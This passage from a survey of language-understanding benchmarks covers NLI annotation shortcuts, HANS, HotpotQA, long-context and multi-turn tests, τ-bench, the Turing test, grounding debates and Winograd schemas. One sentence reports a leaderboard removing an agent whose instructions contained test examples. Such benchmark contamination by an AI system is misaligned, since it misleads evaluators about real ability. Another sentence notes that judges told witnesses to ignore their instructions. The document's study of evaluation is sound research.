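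It could do this because workers wrote each type of sentence in predictable ways. To contradict a caption, they often added "not" or "nobody", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which rules out almost any other activity. To write a sentence that followed from the caption, they made the details vaguer, changing a dog to an animal and a beach to "outdoors". To write one that might be true, they often added a motive or an adjective. The instructions may have encouraged this, since their example changed dogs in a field to "animals outdoors" and described puppies running "to catch a stick".

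Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of experiment on ten datasets. They measured how strongly a word w gives away a label l with

p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w)

If 95 of 100 second sentences containing "nobody" were contradictions (an invented figure), the probability of a contradiction given that word would be 0.95, and a system could label 95% of those sentences correctly from the word alone. On six of the ten datasets, a model that saw only the second sentence did significantly better than always choosing the most common label. On one of them it scored 86.6%, compared with 80.6% for the best published system, which could see both sentences.

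A model can sometimes succeed for legitimate reasons without reading the whole passage. One dataset contains the sentence "Humans typically have 23 pairs of chromosomes", which a model may correctly label as true without reading anything else. Poliak and colleagues accept that knowledge of the world is arguably part of understanding language. A model that identifies contradictions by the word "nobody", which their writers habitually used, does not show such understanding.

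*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers could still guess the labels from the second sentence alone when language models, instead of crowdworkers, had written it.

To measure how much full systems relied on these clues, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test items into those their classifier got right ("easy") and those it got wrong ("hard"). The best of three leading systems scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI items and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that researchers had overestimated progress. But selecting items this way also lowers the systems' scores on the hard set, because the clues in those items tended to point to a wrong answer. A system that used only the classifier's clues would have scored close to zero on them. To score 72.7%, the best system must also have used the first sentence, so the clues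 inflated its score but don't fully explain it.

### The same words with a different meaning

Even a system that reads both sentences may only be checking whether they share words. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test called HANS to separate word overlap from inference. Compare these two cases:

- "The judge was paid by the actor." Does it follow that the actor paid the judge? Yes.
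- "The actor was paid by the judge." Does it follow that the actor paid the judge? No.

The two starting sentences contain exactly the same words. A system that answers "yes" whenever the starting sentence contains every word of the sentence that follows it will get the first case right and the second wrong. In MNLI's training data, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 examples that supported this rule and 261 that contradicted it, so it was right 89% of the time when it applied.

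HANS has 30,000 sentence pairs made from templates. In half of them, the second sentence does not follow from the first, even though the first contains all its words. Four models trained on MNLI were nearly always right when the second sentence followed. When it didn't, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, while guessing would have given 50%. BERT scored 84% on MNLI but 0% on HANS items that swapped subject and object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" followed by "The lawyer saw the doctor".

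Three linguists averaged 97% on a sample of HANS, while crowdworkers averaged 76%. Some of the sentences confuse people too. In an earlier experiment, some people who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" said that Jerry had played the violin. But the crowdworkers did about equally well whether the right answer was yes (75%) or no (77%), so they were not simply following the overlap rule.

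The failure had more to do with the training data than with what BERT could represent. Other experiments had shown that BERT distinguishes subjects from objects well enough to choose the right verb form. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training set, enlarging it by about 8%, most of the models did very well on HANS, and BERT's MNLI score did not fall.

The repair was sometimes superficial. In one experiment, the team left certain sentence types out of the training data and then tested BERT on them. BERT scored 0% on passive sentences that implied the second sentence, probably because it had been trained on many passives that didn't. It had apparently replaced one rule of thumb with another, much as BiDAF learned to ignore the last sentence of a passage.

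### Shortcuts that need both sentences

Hiding the first sentence exposes some shortcuts, but not necessarily all of them. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) showed why a test can still have shortcuts even if a model fails with the first sentence hidden. Researchers have used this kind of failure to argue that SQuAD is well constructed.

They added one meaningless code word to each sentence of an SNLI pair, so that the two code words together gave away the label:

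| | B in second sentence | D in second sentence | F in second sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in first sentence** | follows | neither | contradicts |
| **C in first sentence** | contradicts | follows | neither |
| **E in first sentence** | neither | contradicts | follows |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so seeing only code word A or only code word B gives no information about the answer. The altered dataset would therefore pass a check that hid either sentence. Yet a model that sees both code words could score 100% by looking up the answer in a table of nine entries, without understanding either sentence.

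Real data contain weaker versions of this. A BERT model that saw only the second sentence of SNLI pairs was right 70.1% of the time. When Feng and colleagues also gave it the last noun of the first sentence, accuracy rose to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the items the first model had missed. In one item it newly got right, the noun was "camera" and the second sentence was "The young boy is crying". The model correctly answered "contradicts", although a boy can cry near a camera. In the photo captions used for training, children near the word "camera" tended to be smiling.

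Test designers can reject items that models solve from only part of the input, but this doesn't guarantee a hard test. The wrong answers in SWAG, a multiple-choice test, were chosen to fool such models, but BERT, which saw the full input, then solved the test easily.

### A two-step question answered in one step

HotpotQA, published in 2018, was meant to require inference across texts. Each question comes with ten Wikipedia paragraphs, two containing the facts the question-writer used and eight included as distractions. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) discusses a question that asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala protects.

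The intended solution has two steps:

1. One paragraph says that the Lomako reserve was established to protect the habitat of the bonobo.
2. Another says that the bonobo was "formerly called the pygmy chimpanzee". The answer is "pygmy chimpanzee".

A reader can take a shortcut and answer the question in one step. The question asks for an animal's former name, and only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal. That paragraph gives the former name, "pygmy chimpanzee", so the reader never needs to find out what lives in the reserve.

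Min and colleagues built a model that could not combine information from different paragraphs. It read each paragraph separately and returned the answer from the one that looked most promising. Its F1 was 67.1%, compared with 69.8% for the best system on the leaderboard for this version of the test. When they cut each question down to five words, starting from the question word, the model still scored 52.1%.

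People could also answer questions without one of the two paragraphs they supposedly needed. On 200 questions that linked two paragraphs through a shared person, place or thing, graduate students scored 87.4% when given all ten paragraphs for each question. A different group, who were missing one of the two linked paragraphs, scored 82.1%.

The team then examined 100 questions of this type by hand. Only 27 needed both steps. In 35, the distracting paragraphs were too weak, as in the bonobo example. In 26, part of the question was redundant. Another 8 were ordinary one-step questions, and the other 4 had wrong or ambiguous answers. HotpotQA's comparison questions were a better test. On those that clearly required two facts, such as "Who was born first, Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively?", the one-paragraph model did little better than chance.

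The model's score dropped to 46.8% when the added paragraphs were chosen to be more distracting, but recovered to 60.1% after training on similar material. Searching all of Wikipedia instead of ten paragraphs lowered it to 38.4%, largely because the search missed relevant paragraphs. For example, the question about the reserve never mentions bonobos, so a keyword search does not find the paragraph about them. A low score in that setting may therefore be weak evidence about reasoning.

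The leading systems of 2019 could have earned their scores without combining two facts, but this does not show that they were unable to do so.

### Long texts

Models can now take in whole books, so researchers can test inference over much longer distances. An early method, the needle-in-a-haystack test, hides one sentence in a long text and asks about it. Models score almost perfectly, but the question usually repeats words from the hidden sentence, so, as with SQuAD, they can find the answer by matching words instead of making inferences across the text.

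*NOLIMA* (2025) removes most of the words shared by the question and the hidden sentence. The hidden sentence might say that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden, so a model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. The test covered 12 models whose developers said they could handle at least 128,000 tokens. GPT-4o, one of the best, scored 99.3% on short texts and 69.7% at 32,000 tokens (roughly 24,000 words).

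A comparison from November 2026 suggests that the lack of word overlap matters a great deal, at least for small models. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports results for two small open models on NoLiMa and on a more conventional question-answering task from the RULER test.

| Accuracy (%) by length in tokens | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
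|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, RULER questions | 86.4 | 82.4 | 80.8 | 77.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NoLiMa | 36.7 | 32.9 | 27.2 | 17.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, RULER questions | 85.2 | 80.0 | 77.0 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, NoLiMa | 30.6 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 4.0 |

The two tasks differ in more than word overlap, so word overlap may not explain the whole gap. Still, a developer who looked only at the RULER rows would think both models read long texts fairly well.

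The models may have more trouble finding the right sentence than drawing the conclusion from it. In the same paper, adjusting how Qwen2.5-7B represents word positions, depending on the question, was alone enough to raise its NoLiMa score at 4,000 tokens from 36.7% to 56.5%. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title using an extended version of NoLiMa, with texts of up to a million characters, in which models must cite the sentence that supports their answer. One variant adds a sentence that contradicts real-world facts, so a model that relies on its general knowledge instead of the text can go wrong.

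NoLiMa is a good test of whether a model can manage without matching words, but it is not a full test of inference across a passage, because the answer depends on one sentence and a piece of general knowledge, and the rest of the text is padding. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) describes NoCha, a test that comes closer. Readers of a novel wrote pairs of slightly different claims about it, one true and one false. Matching words helps little, because both claims share about as many words with the book. The evidence is also part of the story and may be spread across it, whereas NoLiMa's inserted sentence can stand out from the surrounding text. NoCha's first results are from 2024, so they cover models that are now several generations old.

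### Where models stood in 2025 and 2026

AI systems have mostly reached human parity on the older tests. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* states that leading systems meet or exceed the human level on SuperGLUE and on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Systems have also nearly matched people on MNLI, where crowdworkers score about 92%. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) reported 86.7% accuracy in *BERT*, and RoBERTa reached a little over 90% a year later. Many of the remaining errors seem to involve ambiguous items, judging by the 40 wrong answers from Llama 3.1 described earlier.

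AI systems still had difficulty with long texts in early 2026, which the same *AI Index* discusses in a section entitled "The Gap Between Long Context Windows and Deep Understanding". *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) collected March scores on the eight-item version of MRCR v2, which tests whether models can retrieve hidden items from very long inputs. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% and Gemini 3 Pro 24.5% at a million tokens, while GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% on inputs between about half a million and a million tokens. Developers advertised all three models as able to handle a million tokens. Chroma's *Context Rot* found that 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and versions of Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, became less reliable on longer inputs even when the task was simple. Chroma benefits from this conclusion because it sells software for retrieving short extracts from large collections, but the other results also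 support it.

Newer models have since replaced all of these, and Claude and Gemini scored more than 50 points apart, so one model's score is a poor guide to another's. The figures also come without human scores for comparison. A million tokens is around 750,000 words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read, and few people would remember one particular sentence from it. With a search function, they might do very well on ordinary needle tests but much worse on NoLiMa, where they wouldn't know which word to search for. These results therefore show that models do worse on long texts than on short ones, but not that they do worse than people.

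Human scores are available for inference on unfamiliar material, but for older models. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, argues that language models do well on inference when the test resembles their training data and that their accuracy falls quickly when it doesn't. Part of the evidence is a 2024 study of sentence pairs from computer science journals:

| Scientific inference | F1 (%) |
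|---|---|
| Human experts | 89.3 |
| Human non-experts | 79.8 |
| RoBERTa, trained on the task | 77.2 |
| Llama 2, with three examples in the prompt | 51.8 |

RoBERTa was 12 points behind the experts but less than three behind the non-experts, so whether it had nearly reached "the human level" depends on which group it is compared with. The study gives little support to the claim of a rapid decline, since RoBERTa lost only about 2% on a branch of computer science it had not trained on. Lappin offers better evidence from an experiment in which BERT trained on meaningless sentences and still scored suspiciously well on meaningful ones, which suggests that it relied on surface patterns.

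Lappin concludes that models are still "at a significant distance from human performance" on general inference. But the inference experiments Lappin cites tested only BERT, SciBERT, XLNet, RoBERTa, Llama 2 and Mistral, which were all out of date by 2026. This repeats the mistake Bowman described in 2021 of using results from older models to judge current ones. A fair test would compare a current model with experts in the field on the same scientific sentence pairs.

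## What do benchmarks miss when they leave out dialogue?

In a reading test, a system gets the whole passage and a complete question, and it replies once. In conversation, people often have to work out a request over several turns. Suppose someone phones a restaurant to book a table for Friday. The person who answers has to ask how many people are coming, find out that the caller means Friday of next week, wait while the caller checks with a friend, and change the booking when a party of four becomes six. By the end, both of them should have the same understanding of the booking.

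Conversation requires skills that answering a single question does not, including keeping track of what the participants have agreed, asking when something is unclear, repairing misunderstandings, taking turns, and revising earlier answers. A system can match the human score on SQuAD without using any of them.

### Common ground

Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, describe a recorded exchange in which Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. Barbara replies "have a car?" and answers "no" only after Alan says "yeah". Clark and Brennan argue that Alan had not succeeded in asking the question until Barbara had understood it and he could tell that she had.

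What the two have established that they both know and accept is their common ground. Adding to it takes two steps. The speaker presents something, and the listener then gives evidence of having understood it. The evidence can be an "uh-huh", a fitting reply or simply continued attention. People don't aim for perfect understanding, only for enough to serve their purpose. Someone taking down a library book's number may repeat it back, while a nod will do for gossip. (Clark and Brennan call this process "grounding", which is different from connecting words to the world.)

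Speakers also leave things unfinished on purpose, because it often takes less effort overall to give a rough description and let the listener help than to work out a perfect one alone. Incomplete requests are therefore normal, and the listener shares the job of completing them.

Switchboard, the best-known speech benchmark, consists entirely of phone conversations, but the systems that matched human transcribers on it only had to write down the words. The 2016 system could mistake a hesitant "uh" for an agreeing "uh-huh" with almost no effect on its score, and it never had to identify what the callers had agreed on or reply to them.

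### Why evaluators avoid dialogue

Dialogue is hard to score because there is rarely one right reply. If a customer says "I need to change my flight", an agent could reasonably ask for the booking number, the new date or the reason. Each reply also changes what the customer says next, so two systems that start with the same request soon face different tests. People can judge the results, but hiring them is expensive, and no two people will behave the same way when a researcher repeats the test.

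Researchers therefore use substitutes, such as a fixed history, in which the model reads an unfinished conversation and writes only the next reply. Every model gets the same test, but none has to deal with the consequences of its own earlier replies. Scoring can still be difficult. Gupta and Siegel report in *MultiChallenge Update* that they revised about 54 tasks in a test of multi-turn conversation to make them less ambiguous, and switched to a judge model that agreed better with human raters.

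Another substitute is the preference vote, in which users compare two replies and vote for the one they prefer. The users and their questions are real, but a user who doesn't know the answer may choose a wrong reply that sounds confident.

The third substitute is a simulated user, a language model that plays the customer. It is cheap and can respond to any message from the system, but it may behave differently from a person.

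### The same task in pieces

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measures what happens when simulated users give a request bit by bit. The requests are 600 instructions from existing benchmarks, each split into pieces.

One instruction is a school mathematics problem. Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long it will take him to have 60. In the version split across several messages, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages give the rate, the target and finally the melting. A model given only the rate and the target might answer three hours. The melting removes eight snowballs an hour, so the model then has to change its answer to five hours.

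GPT-4o-mini played the user, choosing which piece of information to reveal next and rewording it to fit the conversation. The tested model wasn't told that more was coming. It could try an answer after every message, and the conversation ended as soon as it gave a correct one.

Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times with each of 15 models. Scores were 39% lower on average when the instructions came in pieces. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1, whose scores fell by an average of 38%, or about 27 points.

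| GPT-4.1, score out of 100 | Original instruction | Pieces in one message | One piece at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Software commands | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summaries | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

The middle column shows that the rewording did little harm. Across all the models, scores were 95.1% of the original level when the models received all the pieces in one message. Strong models lost about as large a share of their scores as weak ones, and the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest.

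The models often gave a complete answer too early, guessing the missing details and then sticking to those guesses. Splitting the instructions into just two pieces was enough to cause problems. Repeating all the information in a final message helped only partly. On four of the tasks, it raised GPT-4o's average from 59.1 to 76.6, compared with 93.0 when the model received the original instructions all at once.

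Laban and colleagues attribute most of the loss to unreliability. For the scores from repeated runs of the same task, they define

aptitude = 90th percentile

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. But aptitude here means a model's 90th-percentile score, which is a low bar. A model that solves a pass/fail task in only two of ten conversations still scores 100. The models could therefore still do most of the tasks some of the time, but that won't help a user who has only one conversation.

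Translation was an exception. GPT-4o's BLEU score was 40.9 when it received a German document two sentences at a time and 35.9 when it received the whole document at once. A new sentence rarely makes the translation of an earlier one wrong, so the model could add to what it had already written. Even a translation benchmark spread over several turns could therefore miss this weakness.

The experiment didn't test people in the assistant's role, so the 39% compares models only with themselves and doesn't measure how far they are behind people. People would probably ask for the missing numbers more often, but they also forget details and jump to conclusions.

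### Repeats on newer models

The loss is smaller in newer models but has not disappeared. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test on these models and found a 33% loss. Some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python programming.

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on the same six kinds of task. The average loss was 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5, 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for the small model Qwen3-14B. In the original experiment, GPT-4o's average over the six tasks fell by about 28 points. The repeat used different settings and scored only the final answer, so comparing Luna's loss with the 2025 results would exaggerate the progress. Within the repeat, Luna's loss was about 29% smaller than GPT-4o's.

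Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, tested ten models on questions from HotpotQA and two similar datasets, and let them search a collection of documents. The average loss was 11.7%. Google's Gemma 4 31B lost only 0.7 points, while Luna, the best model overall, lost 5.4.

Some of this loss occurred even without multiple turns. With BM25, a keyword search method, scores fell 11.7 points when all the pieces came in one message, apparently because the rewording made the search less effective. They recovered 5.2 points when the pieces came one at a time, which gave the system several chances to search.

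AI systems can do worse on follow-up questions even when each request is complete. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups. But the judge could not see the results of earlier tool use, so it may have penalised the model for correctly reusing them.

### Asking or guessing

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes part of the loss to the simulated user, which is passive and doesn't object when the model makes a wrong assumption. Rewriting the user's messages to make the intention clearer recovered much of the lost performance, and the paper concludes that the main problem is not a lack of ability. *Found in Conversation* (2026) supports this view, since training five models on their own answers to complete instructions largely closed the gap.

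These results suggest that the models could do the tasks but had poor conversational habits. That is a good defence of their mathematical ability but a weaker one of their conversational ability, because checking an uncertain assumption is part of a listener's job.

A model's earlier replies can help or hurt its final answer. Li and colleagues replaced all but the last reply with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. On pass/fail tasks, 303 of 595 failed conversations then succeeded, but 195 of 1,329 successful ones failed. Scores rose by 22.3 points on software commands and fell by 13.3 on code, perhaps because an unfinished program is worth keeping. The experiment also illustrates a limitation of fixed histories, because the user's messages stayed the same even when they answered a question from the model that had been removed.

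Evidence about how readily models ask for clarification is mostly indirect. Laban and colleagues noticed in early trials that models often asked about missing information, yet answering too soon was still one of the main problems. In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), extra reasoning raised the scores of five model families by 7 to 14 points, but it helped least with keeping models from acting too early. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes UserBench, which requires models to clarify vague goals as the user's preferences gradually emerge.

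A good measure of a model's questions would record whether people ask at the same points and whether the answers improve the result. A simple count would give a high score to a model that asked about every detail, which would frustrate its users.

### Customer service

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) scores a free conversation by its outcome. The tested model acts as a customer-service agent for a shop or an airline, and a language model plays the customer. One customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the rules allow only the return or the exchange, Davis wants whichever saves more money, but also wants to know both amounts. The agent has to report savings of $54.04 and $41.64 and then enter only the return.

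A program compares the shop's database with the one correct outcome and looks for the two amounts in the agent's messages, so the agent can word its replies however it likes. But the program can miss mistakes made along the way. For example, an agent can still pass even if it breaks the shop's rules by entering the return without asking the customer to confirm.

Yao and colleagues also measured consistency. If a model succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the estimated chance that k attempts will all succeed is

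pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A model that succeeds three times out of four has a pass^2 of 3/6, or 50%. The benchmark averages this over all the tasks.

In 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Its pass^8 on the shop tasks was about 25%. With a 61% chance of success on every task, its pass^8 would have been only 0.61⁸, or about 2%. GPT-4o must therefore have been dependable on some tasks and poor on others.

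These figures are now out of date. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* reports that leading models routinely exceed 80% on the older tasks, which by then included technical support. According to *MUA-RL* (2025), the customer in those support tasks can also use tools, so the customer and the model have to coordinate their actions. Sierra, which created the benchmark, also builds customer-service agents.

Sierra's newer test adds a large collection of company documents. In March 2026, GPT-5.2 completed 25.5% of its tasks on the first try, and its pass^4 was 9.3%. ZenML's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Real-World Knowledge Retrieval and Tool Use* (2026) reports 37.4% for GPT-5.5 by May. Since models do well in the older test's conversations, these low scores probably reflect difficulty with finding and applying the right documents more than difficulty with dialogue.

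Scores on such benchmarks can be too high or too low. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* corrects the older tasks to make scoring more accurate. The maintainers of a separate leaderboard, *TAU-bench Airline*, removed one agent's results in December 2025 because the agent's instructions contained examples from the test.

The simulated customer is another source of error. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) replaced it with people while keeping the agent and the scoring the same, which is the right way to measure its effect. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which also used τ-bench, concludes that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for real ones.

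### Spoken dialogue

In spoken dialogue, a system must also decide when to talk. According to *μ-Bench* (2026), current voice systems such as GPT-Realtime-2 and Gemini 3.8 Live can listen and speak at the same time, so a user can interrupt them, or say "uh-huh" without stopping them. Early tests measured how quickly these systems responded and how they handled interruptions. Newer tests also check whether the system completes a task. In *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026), users withdraw a request, add another or change their priorities while the system is still working.

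*τ-Voice* (2026) turned 278 customer-service tasks into spoken conversations. GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks in text, while voice systems completed 31 to 51% with clean audio and 26 to 38% with background noise and varied accents. A transcription test alone would not reveal a gap of this size.

Voice systems are quickly closing the gap with text systems. Sierra's *τ-voice* reports that the best voice score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, with the last improvement adding 29 points. The previous best was therefore 38%, the top of the range for noisy audio, which suggests that the 67% was also measured on audio with noise and accents. Sierra gives no score for human agents, so the results show that voice systems trail text systems but not how either compares with people.

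Giving voice systems a task in pieces also lowers their scores. In *SCB* (2026), GPT-4o Realtime fell from 81.6% to 76.6%, and a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 80% to 55%. Both models are older than the systems in Sierra's latest results.

### Passing as a person

The best evidence that models converse like people comes from the Turing test. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) analyzes 1,023 games in which a judge exchanged text messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was human. The participants were 126 students and 158 online workers.

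| System | Judged to be the human (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73 |
| Llama 3.1 405B with a persona | 56 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 38 |
| GPT-4.5 | 36 |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 21 |

The instructions told GPT-4.5 to play an introverted 19-year-old who liked internet culture, usually replied in fewer than five words and didn't claim to know much. They doubled GPT-4.5's success rate without changing the model. ELIZA's low score shows that the judges were not simply guessing.

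The test supports a strong but narrow claim that people could not reliably pick out the human in a short text chat with a suitably instructed model. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human significantly more often than they picked the real person, so they must have relied on signs that real people don't always show. Jones and Bergen argue that superficial tricks can't fully explain the result, because the model had to seem more human than a real person each time. But some judges chose ELIZA because they thought an AI would not be so rude, so defying judges' expectations of AI could help a system win.

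The conversations also required little common ground. Judges made small talk in 61% of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Nobody had to agree on a plan or revise it later. A witness who says little also has few earlier statements to contradict. Judges were most accurate when they said something strange or told the witness to ignore its instructions.

The students chose GPT-4.5 with the persona over a fellow student in 69% of their games, while the online workers chose it over the human witness in 76% of theirs. Jones and Bergen suggest that the students may have benefited from common ground with the human witnesses, since they could ask about campus slang or places to have lunch.

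## Do text benchmarks test grounded understanding?

Grounded understanding is the ability to connect words to the things, situations and actions they are about. The judges and witnesses in the Turing test exchanged only text, so a system could chat about coconuts without having to pick one out of a pile of fruit. The translation and reading benchmarks described earlier don't require systems to identify objects either. One long-running argument is that a system trained only on text can't acquire grounded understanding, however high its scores.

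### The dictionary and the octopus

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads to more characters that need defining. A person who already speaks another language might manage it by drawing on experience of the world, as codebreakers do with ancient scripts. Harnad thinks it would be impossible for someone with no first language. The symbol grounding problem is how symbols could mean something to the system that uses them, not only to the people who interpret its output.

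As a solution, Harnad proposed that the senses ground a basic set of words, and that other words get their meaning from definitions built on these. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes, and who learns that a zebra is a horse with stripes, can identify a zebra at first sight. Harnad thought neural networks could learn to recognise the things that the basic words name. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that he posed the problem only for AI built from explicit symbols and rules.

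Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied the grounding problem to language models with a thought experiment. Two people on separate islands send each other messages by undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns to predict one person's replies, then cuts the cable and takes that person's place. It handles small talk well, and when the other islander describes a new coconut catapult, it can get by with "Cool idea, great job!" But when she faces a bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus has no useful reply, because it has never connected any of these words to objects.

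The argument has two premises:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language, namely what speakers use them to convey.
2. Text alone doesn't contain enough information for a learner to work out this relation.
3. So a system trained only on text can't learn meaning.

Bender and Koller write the relation as a set of pairs,

M ⊆ E × I

where E contains expressions and I contains communicative intents. To understand an expression e is to recover the intent i that goes with it. Training text supplies many examples of e and none of i.

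If the argument is right, a text-only system that matches people on a benchmark shows that reaching the human score doesn't require understanding. Bender and Koller accept this consequence for translation. They say accurate translation would not require understanding if systems that had only ever seen separate texts in each language translated as accurately as other systems. The translations would be just as useful, but they would not be evidence of grounded understanding.

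Bender and Koller also predict that a text-only system will fail any sufficiently sensitive test, because people keep finding new things to say. When they tried the bear emergency on GPT-2, a 2019 model, it generated "You're not going to get away with this!" This result is very weak evidence about a model from 2026.

They also say the argument doesn't apply to systems that learn from text paired with photographs, or even from reading-comprehension questions with labelled answers, since the labels add information about how texts are related. For those systems they only recommend caution, because BERT had achieved some of its scores by using shortcuts.

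### Does meaning need objects?

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the first premise. "Justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful, although nobody can point to either. Even the meaning of "postage stamp" depends on a stamp's role rather than its appearance. Someone pays for a stamp and attaches it to a letter to have the letter delivered. People could imagine stamps made of clear glass, or ants that used scents as stamps. On this view, a word's meaning lies mostly in its relations to other concepts, and text contains a lot of information about those relations.

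Piantadosi and Hill treat reference to objects as one optional part of meaning, and accept that the octopus wouldn't know what a coconut looks like. So they agree with Bender and Koller that it would fail to find the coconut. The two pairs disagree about whether the octopus therefore has no grasp of meaning or just less than people have.

In *Language Models Model Language*, Borchmann (2025) defines language as everything people say and write, and considers the success of language models strong support for this view. Most words get their meaning from their connections with other words, but people have to take the meaning of a few as given, like axioms in mathematics, or the definitions would be circular. Harnad's account of the zebra also rests on a few basic words, but he wants the system to connect them to the world through its senses. Borchmann thinks this demand is misguided and would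 judge a model by how well it has mastered the relations within text. A text benchmark can test that mastery but not the sensory connection Harnad wants.

Some philosophers think relations within text give a model's words no meaning. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) makes this claim even about "and", whose meaning many supporters of the relational view equate with simple rules of logic.

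Another reply is that speakers can refer to an object without having had contact with it. People can talk about the Andromeda galaxy because they belong to a community that has long used the name. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Mandelkern and Linzen argue that language models may inherit the ability to refer to things from that community in much the same way.

### How much of the world is in the text?

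The second premise can be partly tested by experiment. Piantadosi and Hill cite a study in which a model trained only on text recovered key features of how colours relate to one another, and another in which a few examples were enough to align such relations with the real ones. If a model has learned from text that orange lies between red and yellow, it can roughly locate orange once it is shown red and yellow. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes a similar result for objects, in which a simple linear transformation maps word vectors from a language model onto vectors from an image model.

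Bender and Koller give a cleaner example, in which a model has read all the Java programs on GitHub, a code-sharing site, but has never seen one run. They say it would be unfair to ask the model what a program will output, because its training data lack the necessary information. Colleagues objected that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which state what a program should return for a given input. Bender and Koller concede that a model could learn from these tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise them.

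This concession is significant because ordinary text also contains many statements about what follows from what. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) recounts a proof by Merrill and colleagues that such statements are enough to emulate meaning in certain restricted kinds of language. Text therefore holds more information about the world than the octopus story suggests, though the proof doesn't show that it holds enough to emulate meaning in a language like English.

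Many current models learn from images and sound as well as text. Products built on them can also take actions and feed the results back into the model, as Lin (2026) notes in *Six misconceptions about large language models*. Bender and Koller's argument doesn't rule out grounded understanding in such systems, but a text-only benchmark still can't show whether a model can connect its words to images.

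### The trophy and the suitcase

Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern (2012), in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, thought that text could be enough if the questions required knowledge of the world. They proposed pairs of sentences like these, in which the reader has to say what "it" refers to:

- "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." Here "it" is the trophy.
- "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small." Here "it" is the suitcase.

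The two sentences in each pair differ by only one word, but that word changes the answer. The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a rule such as "pick the nearest noun" will be right only half the time on average. Levesque and colleagues also avoided pairs that a system could solve by word association, rejecting a sentence about a racecar passing a school bus because "racecar" often occurs near "fast". They believed that a system would have to work out what was happening in the sentence to do better than guessing.

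In the only Winograd Schema Challenge competition, in 2016, the best system got 58% right. By November 2019, a system had scored 90.1% on the standard set of 273 sentences. People scored 92.1% in one study, which used 143 of those sentences, and 86.5% in another, so whether the system had reached the human level depended on which study it was compared with. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues explain in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) that the successful systems were language models trained on huge amounts of text and, in many cases, on similar pronoun problems. Such a model can replace "it" with each candidate and choose the version it gives the higher probability.

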